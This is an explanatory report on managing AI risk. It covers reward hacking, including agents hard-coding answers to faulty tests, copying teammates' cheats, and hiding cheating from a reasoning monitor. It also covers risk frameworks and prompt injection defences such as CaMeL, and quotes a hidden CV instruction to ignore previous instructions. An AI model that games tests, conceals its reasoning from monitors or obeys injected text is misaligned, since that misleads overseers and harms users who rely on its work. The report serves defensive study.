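Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. It happens because designers often cannot measure what they want cheaply, so they measure something close to it. Suppose a developer is training an agent to match invoices:

1. The developer wants correct matches. Checking each one would take a clerk ten minutes, so the developer scores the agent on the share of invoices it marks as matched.
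2. The agent practises on batches of 100 invoices. In each batch, 90 have a matching order and 10 do not.
3. In one attempt, the agent matches the 90 and sends the other 10 to a clerk. It scores 90.
4. The agent's behaviour varies from attempt to attempt. In another, it attaches the 10 stray invoices to orders for similar amounts, and scores 100.
5. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After thousands of batches, the agent forces a match whenever it cannot find one.
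6. The agent now has a perfect score, and its user pays 10 invoices in every 100 that a clerk should have questioned.

The agent does not need to understand that it is cheating, and the scoring program contains no bug. More training makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever earns the score. The score also stops working as a warning sign, since it rises as the agent's work deteriorates.

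Penalising a shortcut once someone notices it can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to check agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training score and trained hard against it, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

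### Cheating that spreads between agents

Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design, sample size and main outcome before it began.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was faulty. For a program that adds two numbers, a faulty test might expect 2 + 3 to equal 6. Correct code would fail this test, but an agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3. Agents were told not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

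7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some teams started cheating without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

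Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, possibly because even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others were planted to be honest. The record did not show which work the system had accepted. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only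 12%.

These percentages do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. About four in five of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The other OpenAI models and two small open models reacted in the same direction, some less strongly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

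The habit did not always last either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Evidence from outside Vaid's experiments suggests that the first cheat does not have to be planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports on a group of agents assigned to prove mathematical theorems. One agent found it could make an unproved statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

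In real incidents, it is harder to tell whether an agent copied bad behaviour or was already inclined towards it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. Bad behaviour seems to have spread among them, but an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

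For a company, the most useful comparison is between the 7% and the 94%, because the same model, under the same rule against cheating, behaved very differently once it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. A company that tests one agent alone and then deploys fifty with a shared record has therefore not tested the system it will use.

### A technology that might improve itself

Some people draw a much wider conclusion from AI's unusual features. In the May 2026 essay that Kapoor and Narayanan replied to, Thompson praised *AI as Normal Technology* and accepted that much of the evidence fitted it. At the time, US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation.

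As Thompson describes it, the opposing case depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a better model, which in turn builds an even better one. Electricity and cars changed the world, but people had to design every improvement to them. If AI could design its own improvements, its abilities might grow faster than laws and institutions could adapt.

In the Oxford lecture the same month, Clark argued that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it advances as far as he expects. He compared it to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without outside technology. Clark thought AI could reach the equivalent within two years, though he forecast that the first systems able to design their own successors would arrive in December 2028.

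Clark's account of work inside Anthropic bears more directly on risk management. When he returned from leave in February 2026, some colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing agents that wrote it. The company was putting more effort into checking the agents' work and establishing what behaviour was normal for them, which it needed to know before it could set alarms for abnormal behaviour.

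The forecast of self-improvement comes from Clark, who cofounded a company that sells AI, although he also said that an orderly slowdown would probably be good if the world could arrange one. The forecast is about how quickly models will change, and does not show that today's controls fail on today's agents. If it proves right, the assumptions behind controls will go out of date sooner, because the models they describe will soon be replaced. Narayanan made an exception for this possibility in his July 2026 talk. Companies can test for reward hacking now, without relying on a forecast.

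### Employees game targets too

People who see AI risks as familiar can answer much of this by comparing AI to ordinary software. OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* quotes Victoria Pillitteri, who told a NIST workshop that AI systems are in many ways "just smart software". For reward hacking, though, employees are a better comparison. If a call centre rewards short calls, some staff will hang up on difficult customers. Once a manager approves one padded expense claim, more tend to follow.

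Vaid explains the experimental results in much the same way, using research on social influence. People tend to do what they see others in their group doing, and are more willing to break a rule after seeing someone break it with approval.

The comparison holds well for the cause of the problem and for several remedies. Whether the worker is a person or an agent, the measure differs from the goal and someone exploits the gap. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, giving warnings before acceptance, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance, all of which an internal auditor would recognise. The timing of warnings matters a great deal. 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that the record had not labelled, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

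Deterrence carries over less well. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalized. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied a cheat that they could see had been caught and punished. Vaid did not give people the same task, so nobody knows how many of them would have copied it.

Agents built on the same model also resemble one another far more than employees do. Among 84 clerks, some would probably refuse to copy a colleague's trick, and one might report it. In one of Vaid's experiments, all 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, but when the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, all 84 reported the fault. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice of any one employee, and a bad choice leads to correlated failure.

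Some of the differences favour the company. It can run thousands of trials on copies of an agent before giving it any work, which no employer can do with a job applicant. It can also end a session and start again with a new agent, which removed most of the habit of cheating in Vaid's experiments. But the new agent may learn the cheat from the shared record if it is still there. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the spread.

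## The case for keeping existing frameworks and adding to them

The familiar-risk and novel-risk views differ about AI as a whole, but much of the evidence for them concerns particular steps of the risk management cycle. People who take the extension view decide at each step whether to adopt a known method as it stands, adapt it, or invent a new one.

The manufacturer would give all three answers about its invoice agent. It can adopt the £200,000 daily cap unchanged. It has to adapt the phone call to suppliers, because an agent misled by an invoice would never prompt one. The payment software could hold every transfer to an unfamiliar account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. Someone would have to invent a way to show that an agent that handles small invoices well will do the same with large ones.

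### What AI developers left out

Some specialists think AI developers invented risk management methods when they could have adopted existing ones. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticised companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, for doing this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then published policies for managing catastrophic risks, and thirteen other developers had promised to do so. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, found that the published policies generally did not build on or refer to the risk management literature.

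According to SaferAI, developers had not defined how much risk they would tolerate, put even rough numbers on their risks, or searched for risks systematically. Part of its evidence was its own earlier review of OpenAI's policy, but another institute's comparison of company policies with government guidance also supported this criticism.

Campos and colleagues worried most about the missing risk tolerance. Without a limit, a developer can release a series of models, each riskier than the last, while its protections fall further behind, and still not break any of its own rules. In aviation, the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of constant flight by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit for AI too, and they want each developer to set and document its own until regulators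 do.

The proposed remedy uses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for a risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work. The developer decides in advance what level the control indicator must reach if the risk indicator reaches a certain level. If the control indicator can't reach that level, the developer has to pause development.

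In one fictional example, the risk tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year that a model causes $500 million of economic damage. The risk indicator is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. A model that reaches this score needs "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer wants to keep the chance of the damage below 1% a year, and the damage could happen only if criminals stole the model. If experts give thieves with a model at the 60% mark a one-in-five chance of causing it, the developer has to keep the chance of theft below 5% a year. If a more capable model doubled the thieves' chance to two in five, the limit on theft would fall to 2.5%. Any two of tolerance, capability and protection therefore determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few protections against the gravest risks, so in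 practice they mostly have to limit the model's capability.

The one-in-five estimate is the weak point. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a given amount, but they concede that linking test scores to real harm is still difficult. Their remedy takes its structure from established industries, but it depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

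By April 2026 developers had narrowed the three gaps without closing them, judging by the review of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues:

- **Tolerance.** Developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do, and few express them as the likelihood and severity of harm. Meta and OpenAI had linked some thresholds to general scenarios of harm.
- **Numbers.** Estimates of risk were still rare. A group that included several of the SaferAI authors had built nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.
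- **Identification.** Many companies concentrated on a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or automating AI research. They paid less attention to how people would reach the model and what they would connect it to.

Papadatos is an author of both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first, although its other authors come from more than a dozen institutions.

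### Thirty-nine open problems

Ziosi and colleagues went through the risk management cycle and listed 39 unresolved problems with frontier AI. They classified all but one by what is preventing a solution.

| Step | Agreed practice, poorly carried out | Clash with established risk management | No scientific agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Identification | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5, including one unclassified |
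| Analysis | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| All steps | 12 | 18 | 8 | 39 |

Ziosi and colleagues warn that researchers may know too little about a step to state its problems clearly, so a low count of problems does not mean that the step is in good order.

The categories correspond roughly to adopting, adapting and inventing, but the largest one combines two kinds of problem. In some of its 18 problems, developers have departed from a sound method and should return to it. In others, the method itself fails when applied to AI, so developers need a different one.

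Risk managers in other industries begin with planning, when they state what a system is for and how much risk is acceptable. For example, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A frontier model has no single purpose, so its developer has to consider a much wider range of uses and misuses.

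Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But AI developers choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model, and these baselines change over time. If each of ten releases were 5% riskier than the one before, each increase would look small, but the last release would be 63% riskier than the starting point.

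To identify risks, engineers use an established technique called a hazard and operability study. They apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For a cooling pipe, they would ask what happens if no water flows, or too much. The technique relies on knowing what each part should do, which nobody can say for a language model. Fishbone diagrams suit AI better because they start from a harm and work backwards to its possible causes. They work less well when causes reinforce one another, as when competing developers each speed up in response to the other. Ziosi and colleagues found no systematic method for identifying events with no precedent.

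Five of the eight problems without scientific agreement belong to the **analysis** step. Nuclear engineers combine fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, with event trees, which trace an initial event forward to its possible outcomes. Researchers have begun to adapt both to AI but lack good evidence to put into them. Capability tests measure what a model can do, which is only one factor in how likely it is to cause harm.

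Outside assessment of AI has one problem with known remedies and another without. Financial auditors learned long ago that they have a conflict of interest when the company they audit chooses and pays them. In many early "external" audits of AI, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding and rotating auditors from a regulator's list. But experts do not agree on how to give assessors enough access to a model's inner workings without making the model easier to steal or misuse.

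**Evaluation.** Risk managers have methods for adding up different risks, but few researchers have examined whether these methods work for frontier AI. It is unclear, for example, how to combine financial losses from cyberattacks with discrimination against job applicants, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release.

Several industries use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use them for some risks. But engineers developed the approach for mature systems, and it can't rule out hazards that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues therefore leave open whether it suits a technology that changes as fast as AI.

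Under safety standards, designers should first remove the hazard from the product, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings. Design comes first because guards can fail and people ignore warnings, whereas a safe design is likely to stay safe.

This ranking is harder to apply to AI. The nearest equivalent to a safe design is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can leave a model without knowledge of complex scientific subjects, but does not reliably prevent simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability after training, which they call unlearning. This works in most situations, but a determined user can often restore the ability with carefully chosen prompts or a little more training. A company that applied the usual ranking without checking could rely most on a measure that an attacker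 can undo.

### How much is new in two American frameworks

The US standards agency NIST is testing the extension view on a large scale. Federal agencies and many companies build their security programmes from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems. NIST is now writing overlays for AI, which select the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and explain how to apply them. When NIST announced the project in August 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reported that it would adapt existing federal standards to AI's unique vulnerabilities.

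In January, NIST (2026) issued a draft outline covering predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine breakdowns or ranks job applicants. It works through 11 controls, all from the existing catalogue. Five belong to the standard set that NIST assumes an organisation already has in place. NIST adds explanatory guidance to all 11 without changing the requirements. For the control on scanning for weaknesses, it also recommends when to scan, including after any significant change to the model. NIST proposes another 48 controls from the catalogue and asks reviewers whether AI needs any that the catalogue lacks.

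Some of the added guidance is useful. NIST's guidance on least privilege, for instance, recommends giving each automated service its own identity and restricting it to particular data and computers. A security team would recognise the principle but might not have thought to apply it to the software that retrains a model.

The absence of changed requirements is weaker evidence for the extension view than it looks, because NIST began with one of the easier cases. A program that predicts breakdowns from sensor readings does not follow instructions in plain language or take a series of actions on its own. NIST also plans overlays for language models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. It had meant to publish the first formal drafts, an overview and the predictive AI overlay, by the end of June 2026. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems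 COSIS*, last updated in October, still lists only the original concept paper and the January outline. (NIST changed the project's name after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

The US Treasury's framework for finance adds far more text. The Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, describes it as an adaptation of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to financial services. The Treasury released the framework on 19 February 2026 as non-binding guidance, but the law firm ZwillGen expects it to influence bank examinations, internal audits and supplier contracts (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026).

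KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) gives the fullest count of the framework's contents. KPMG, a consultancy, contributed to the framework and sells related services. The framework keeps NIST's four functions and adds 230 control objectives, each stating something an institution should achieve: 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. It draws partly on the model risk guidance that US bank supervisors already use. KPMG describes the framework as a supplement to existing risk management, not a replacement for it.

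The number of objectives, 230, is a poor guide to how many new kinds of control a bank would need. For example, one objective is to keep track of the laws that apply to AI and build them into the institution's policies and operations. A bank already does this for other laws and only needs to add the ones that apply to AI.

Adding to an existing framework may avoid the work of building a separate one, but the additions can still be large. The Cyber Risk Institute's framework for financial services, for example, begins with a questionnaire that places an institution in one of four stages of AI adoption. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the number of control objectives rises from 21 at the first stage to 126, 193 and finally 230. At the second stage, an institution uses AI only for isolated, non-critical tasks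 and gives it no sensitive data. A small lender that uses AI to tidy up meeting notes could therefore face 126 objectives, more than half of the full list.

### The European Union does both

European lawmakers have extended an old law to AI and also written a new one. For decades, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if the injured person cannot prove that the manufacturer was careless. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, extends this rule to software, including AI.

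The AI Act is a separate law whose AI-specific duties depend on what a system does and how much harm it could cause. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

If AI software in a medical device injures a patient, the directive helps to decide who pays compensation, while the Act covers what the maker should do to prevent the injury and whom it has to inform. A court can settle a compensation claim long after the injury, but a developer needs to know its duties before it releases anything.

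Much of the AI Act's content is also familiar, even though it is a separate law. A code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the Act. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the code calls for developers to estimate risks, compare them with acceptance criteria, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. It also calls for independent assessors under certain conditions and for monitoring after release. All of these practices come from older risk management, so the Act's existence does not show that lawmakers found the existing methods useless.

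### When an old control hides a new failure

Critics of the extension view can object that adding controls may make it harder to see where the old ones no longer work. Suppose an auditor finds that a company has implemented all 59 of NIST's controls for predictive AI. The audit would look complete, but it wouldn't show whether the controls work, and some may rest on assumptions that AI has made false.

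One of the 11 worked examples is impact analysis, in which an organisation studies the effects of a change before making it. In its AI guidance, NIST warns that minor changes to a system's configuration could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The warning is sound, but impact analysis handles this problem poorly, because engineers often can't predict what a small change to a model will do. A company can truthfully tell an auditor that it analysed a change, and so meet the requirement, even if the analysis could not have found the problem.

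The same draft compares checking a model's inputs for hidden commands with spotting SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a box meant for a name or address. Database commands follow a strict grammar, which helps software separate them from ordinary data. The comparison is reasonable for a program that receives sensor readings, but it would mislead a company that applied it to an agent that reads invoices, because a hidden instruction to that agent is written in ordinary English like the rest of the page.

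Ziosi and colleagues raise a related concern about evidence. In older industries, practitioners know from long experience how well a control works and where it fails. Many AI controls are too new for that. A risk register may still list a fire door and a filter for harmful prompts in the same column, although the company knows far more about how well the door works.

Defenders of the extension view reply that a separate framework would not supply the missing knowledge either. The eight problems without scientific agreement remain unsolved whether a company records them in its main risk register or in a separate one for AI. A separate system also has drawbacks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that uncoordinated efforts on AI risk can duplicate work and create confusion about which rules apply where. Even if everyone at the manufacturer followed procedure, an AI committee might approve the invoice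 agent without knowing when directors lift the payment cap, and the finance team might raise the cap without knowing how the agent had performed in tests.

Starting afresh can also mean losing lessons that other industries learned through experience. Campos and colleagues point to several about how companies are organised. Executives who take risks should not also advise on them. Internal auditors should report to the board, so that the managers they examine can't silence them. Airlines protect staff who report mistakes, because people who expect punishment keep quiet. These practices don't depend on how a language model works, so an AI company can adopt them unchanged.

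The developers' own policies are the closest thing to a trial of separate AI governance. They did not define a tolerance for risk, which an experienced risk manager would have asked for at the start. This gives some support to the case for adding to existing frameworks, but Campos and colleagues show only that the policies departed from good practice in other fields, not that the departure caused harm. Developers may also have had a reason to start with capabilities, which they can measure, when they could not yet estimate likelihoods.

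The reply works better against the case for a separate system than against the objection about hidden failures. A company that keeps its old controls still has to find out which of them AI has weakened. NIST's draft template could help with this because it includes a line for the assumptions behind each control. NIST now uses that line mostly to record what an organisation already has in place, such as existing processes that its impact analyses can build on. The line could also record what must be true of the technology for the control to work. For impact analysis, it might read, "Engineers can tell which parts of the system a change will affect." A reviewer who knows that this is false for a retrained model would ask the company to repeat all of its tests before using the new version.

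## Do known fixes work on new weaknesses? The test of prompt injection

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection in a new setting. In both, someone supplies text that a system should treat as data, and the system follows it as an instruction. Engineers have a fix for SQL injection and know exactly which assumption it relies on, so prompt injection is a precise test of whether a known fix works on AI.

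### The cure for SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer types a supplier's name into a search box, and the program pastes the name between quotation marks to make a command:

`SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

This works until somebody searches for a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien. The apostrophe closes the quotation after the O, and the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command. Here the result is only an error message, but an attacker could type a working command in place of a name and might be able to read or change the whole database.

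A programmer could try to reject suspicious names, but would have to foresee every trick and might turn away O'Brien as well. Parameterised queries remove the cause instead. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and sends the name separately:

`SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

With the placeholder, the command does the same thing no matter what the clerk types. The database can only compare the input, whether it is O'Brien or something malicious, with the names on its list, so it can't treat the input as a command.

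This fix took years to spread. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. By 2010 many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better methods and safer default settings, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C, the technical director at the Centre who wrote the paper, fears that companies adding AI to most of their software will repeat this history.

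### Why it does not work inside a language model

In David C's main example, a recruiter's system tells a language model to score whether each applicant's CV meets the requirements of a job. One applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter doesn't notice the sentence, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may follow it.

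The recruiter's programmer can't send the CV separately from the instruction, as they could with a parameterised query, because the model has only one input. Software breaks both into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and joins them in a single sequence. The model then predicts one token after another. It processes every token in the same way, whereas a database treats commands and values differently. David C concludes that developers may never be able to remove prompt injection as completely as they removed SQL injection.

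Developers try to teach models the difference. They mark where untrusted text begins and ends, train models to prioritize the user's instructions, or add software that looks for suspicious text. David C expects these methods to make attacks harder but not to stop them, because they impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't make one. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly.

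A large public competition tested how well this training works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see much more of the agent's work than a real attacker usually can, so a real attempt would probably succeed less often.

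But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 200 different invoices has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts don't help against a parameterised query, because it blocks every one of them.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, at least on fixed tests. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their benchmark without any protection outside the model. They warn that attackers who adapt to a particular model may still succeed. In June 2026, a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

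The argument about tokens explains why a model can't guarantee the separation, but it doesn't set a limit on how rare developers can make failures. A very low failure rate may be good enough for a recruiter who reads every shortlisted CV anyway, but not for a company whose agent can move £2 million.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a different old problem, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a company's printing service can write to any folder, and a junior employee who isn't allowed to change the payroll records asks it to save a document over them. The usual fix is for the service to check the employee's permissions, not its own, before it writes anything.

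A language model can't reliably make that check, because it can't reliably tell whose request it is processing. It receives the applicant's words and the recruiter's as one sequence of text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

Most of the advice that follows would be familiar to any security team. It applies least privilege strictly, so that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email should have no more access than the company would give that stranger. This is the usual fix for a confused deputy, except that ordinary software outside the model has to enforce it.

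David C also recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, enforced by software that contains no language model. Companies should log the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones may reveal them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

The recruiter could follow this advice by letting the model score CVs but not send invitations or open other applicants' files. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a design for CV screening in which a separate model with no tools handles each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as a number. A dishonest applicant could still inflate their own score, but couldn't change anyone else's. If the recruiter can't accept that risk, people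 would have to do the scoring.

Real incidents support the emphasis on old principles. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, examined eleven attacks on AI products. In all eleven, the system failed to control where information could go, and in more than half the agent also had more access than it needed. The paper recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, and enforcing security in the system around it.

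But it also explains why least privilege is harder to apply to agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent may match invoices and then book flights, so a person or a program has to work out the right permissions for each task from a request in ordinary language.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design meant to solve this problem. It follows a principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state for agents in general: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

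*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how it works. Suppose a clerk asks the manufacturer's agent to pay today's invoice from Harlow Steel, an imaginary supplier.

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program:

```
invoice = read_invoice("Harlow Steel", today)
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", invoice)
account = ask_reader("Which account is it payable to?", invoice)
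pay(account, amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It is the only part of the system that can operate tools such as the payment software.
3. To get the total and the account number, the interpreter passes the invoice to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.
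4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the invoice carries the invoice's tag.
5. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short piece of code that examines the action, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the action.

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account and email the supplier list to a stranger. The planning model never receives that instruction. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model can't send an email, and the program contains no line that sends one. CaMeL applies the idea behind parameterised queries outside the model, by having the agent commit to a command before the data arrives.

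The quarantined model might still return the wrong account number, because it has to interpret a document to find the number and hostile text can distort its interpretation. A database doesn't have this problem, since it only stores or compares values. The tags and policies deal with this. If the company's policy allows payments only to account numbers from its own supplier file, the interpreter refuses this payment because the tag shows that the number came from the invoice. But someone at the company has to think of that policy and write it.

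### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. Testers run each task unchanged to see whether the agent can do it, then run it again with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads.

Several groups re-tested CaMeL in 2026. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran it on 15 mostly small open-weight models. Peters-Gill and colleagues used five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and split the work among several agents. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with a looser design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) switched CaMeL's policies on and off in the banking tasks.

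| Re-test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16.7% without CaMeL, 0.14% with it | 59.4% without CaMeL, 24.9% with it |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues (no policies) | 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it | On a separate set of industrial tasks, 21.6 percentage points fewer with CaMeL |
| *SecureClaw* | None of 629 with CaMeL | 29 of 97 with CaMeL, 59 of 97 with the looser design |
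| Garby and colleagues | A few with policies off, none with them on | 18 of 48 with policies on, about twice as many with them off |

Three of the four studies came from researchers promoting a rival design, who had a reason to stress CaMeL's drawbacks. The fourth, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, shares an author with the original CaMeL paper. All four nevertheless found that CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and those that measured its effect on usefulness found a substantial loss.

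Part of the loss comes from weak models. Xu and colleagues found that with one small model, CaMeL had no working program to run in 68% of cases. The loss is smaller with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a loss of 13.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, well below the average for all five models.

The rest is harder to remove because it comes from the protection itself. An ordinary agent can change its plan when it reads something unexpected, but CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every step. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to this requirement. Policies also block legitimate work when a task requires the agent to act on something it has read.

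CaMeL also costs more to run. AI companies usually charge by the token, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with CaMeL, the median task on GPT-4o used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

To avoid writing policies by hand, a company can have the agent's own model list the permitted actions for each task. Xu and colleagues tested one such design, Progent. It reduced the attack success rate from 16.7% to 4.9%, but some attacks still succeeded on 14 of the 15 models, and larger models did not write safer lists. Least privilege protects a company poorly if the model it is meant to restrain also sets the limits.

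Their own design, CapLite, takes that job away from the model. Ordinary code uses the tool descriptions to identify which details matter, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. It allows the payment only if the user's request states those details. If the clerk asks the agent to pay whatever Harlow Steel is owed, CapLite has to stop and ask, because the amount appears only in the invoice. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, although the test had nobody to answer its questions and counted each question as a failure.

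### When the document is supposed to give the orders

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information, so they designed a small programming language for agents and wrote a computer-checked proof that the language's tracking has no such gaps. An agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Both failures came from the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents of the file. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, which its designers regard as outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. (The other resulted from the way the benchmark scored quotations from hotel reviews.)

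Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, because the user has told the agent to take its instructions from the data. Much business paperwork contains instructions of this kind. An invoice, for example, is meant to specify whom a company should pay and how much. The manufacturer's best defence is still to phone the supplier before paying an unfamiliar account.

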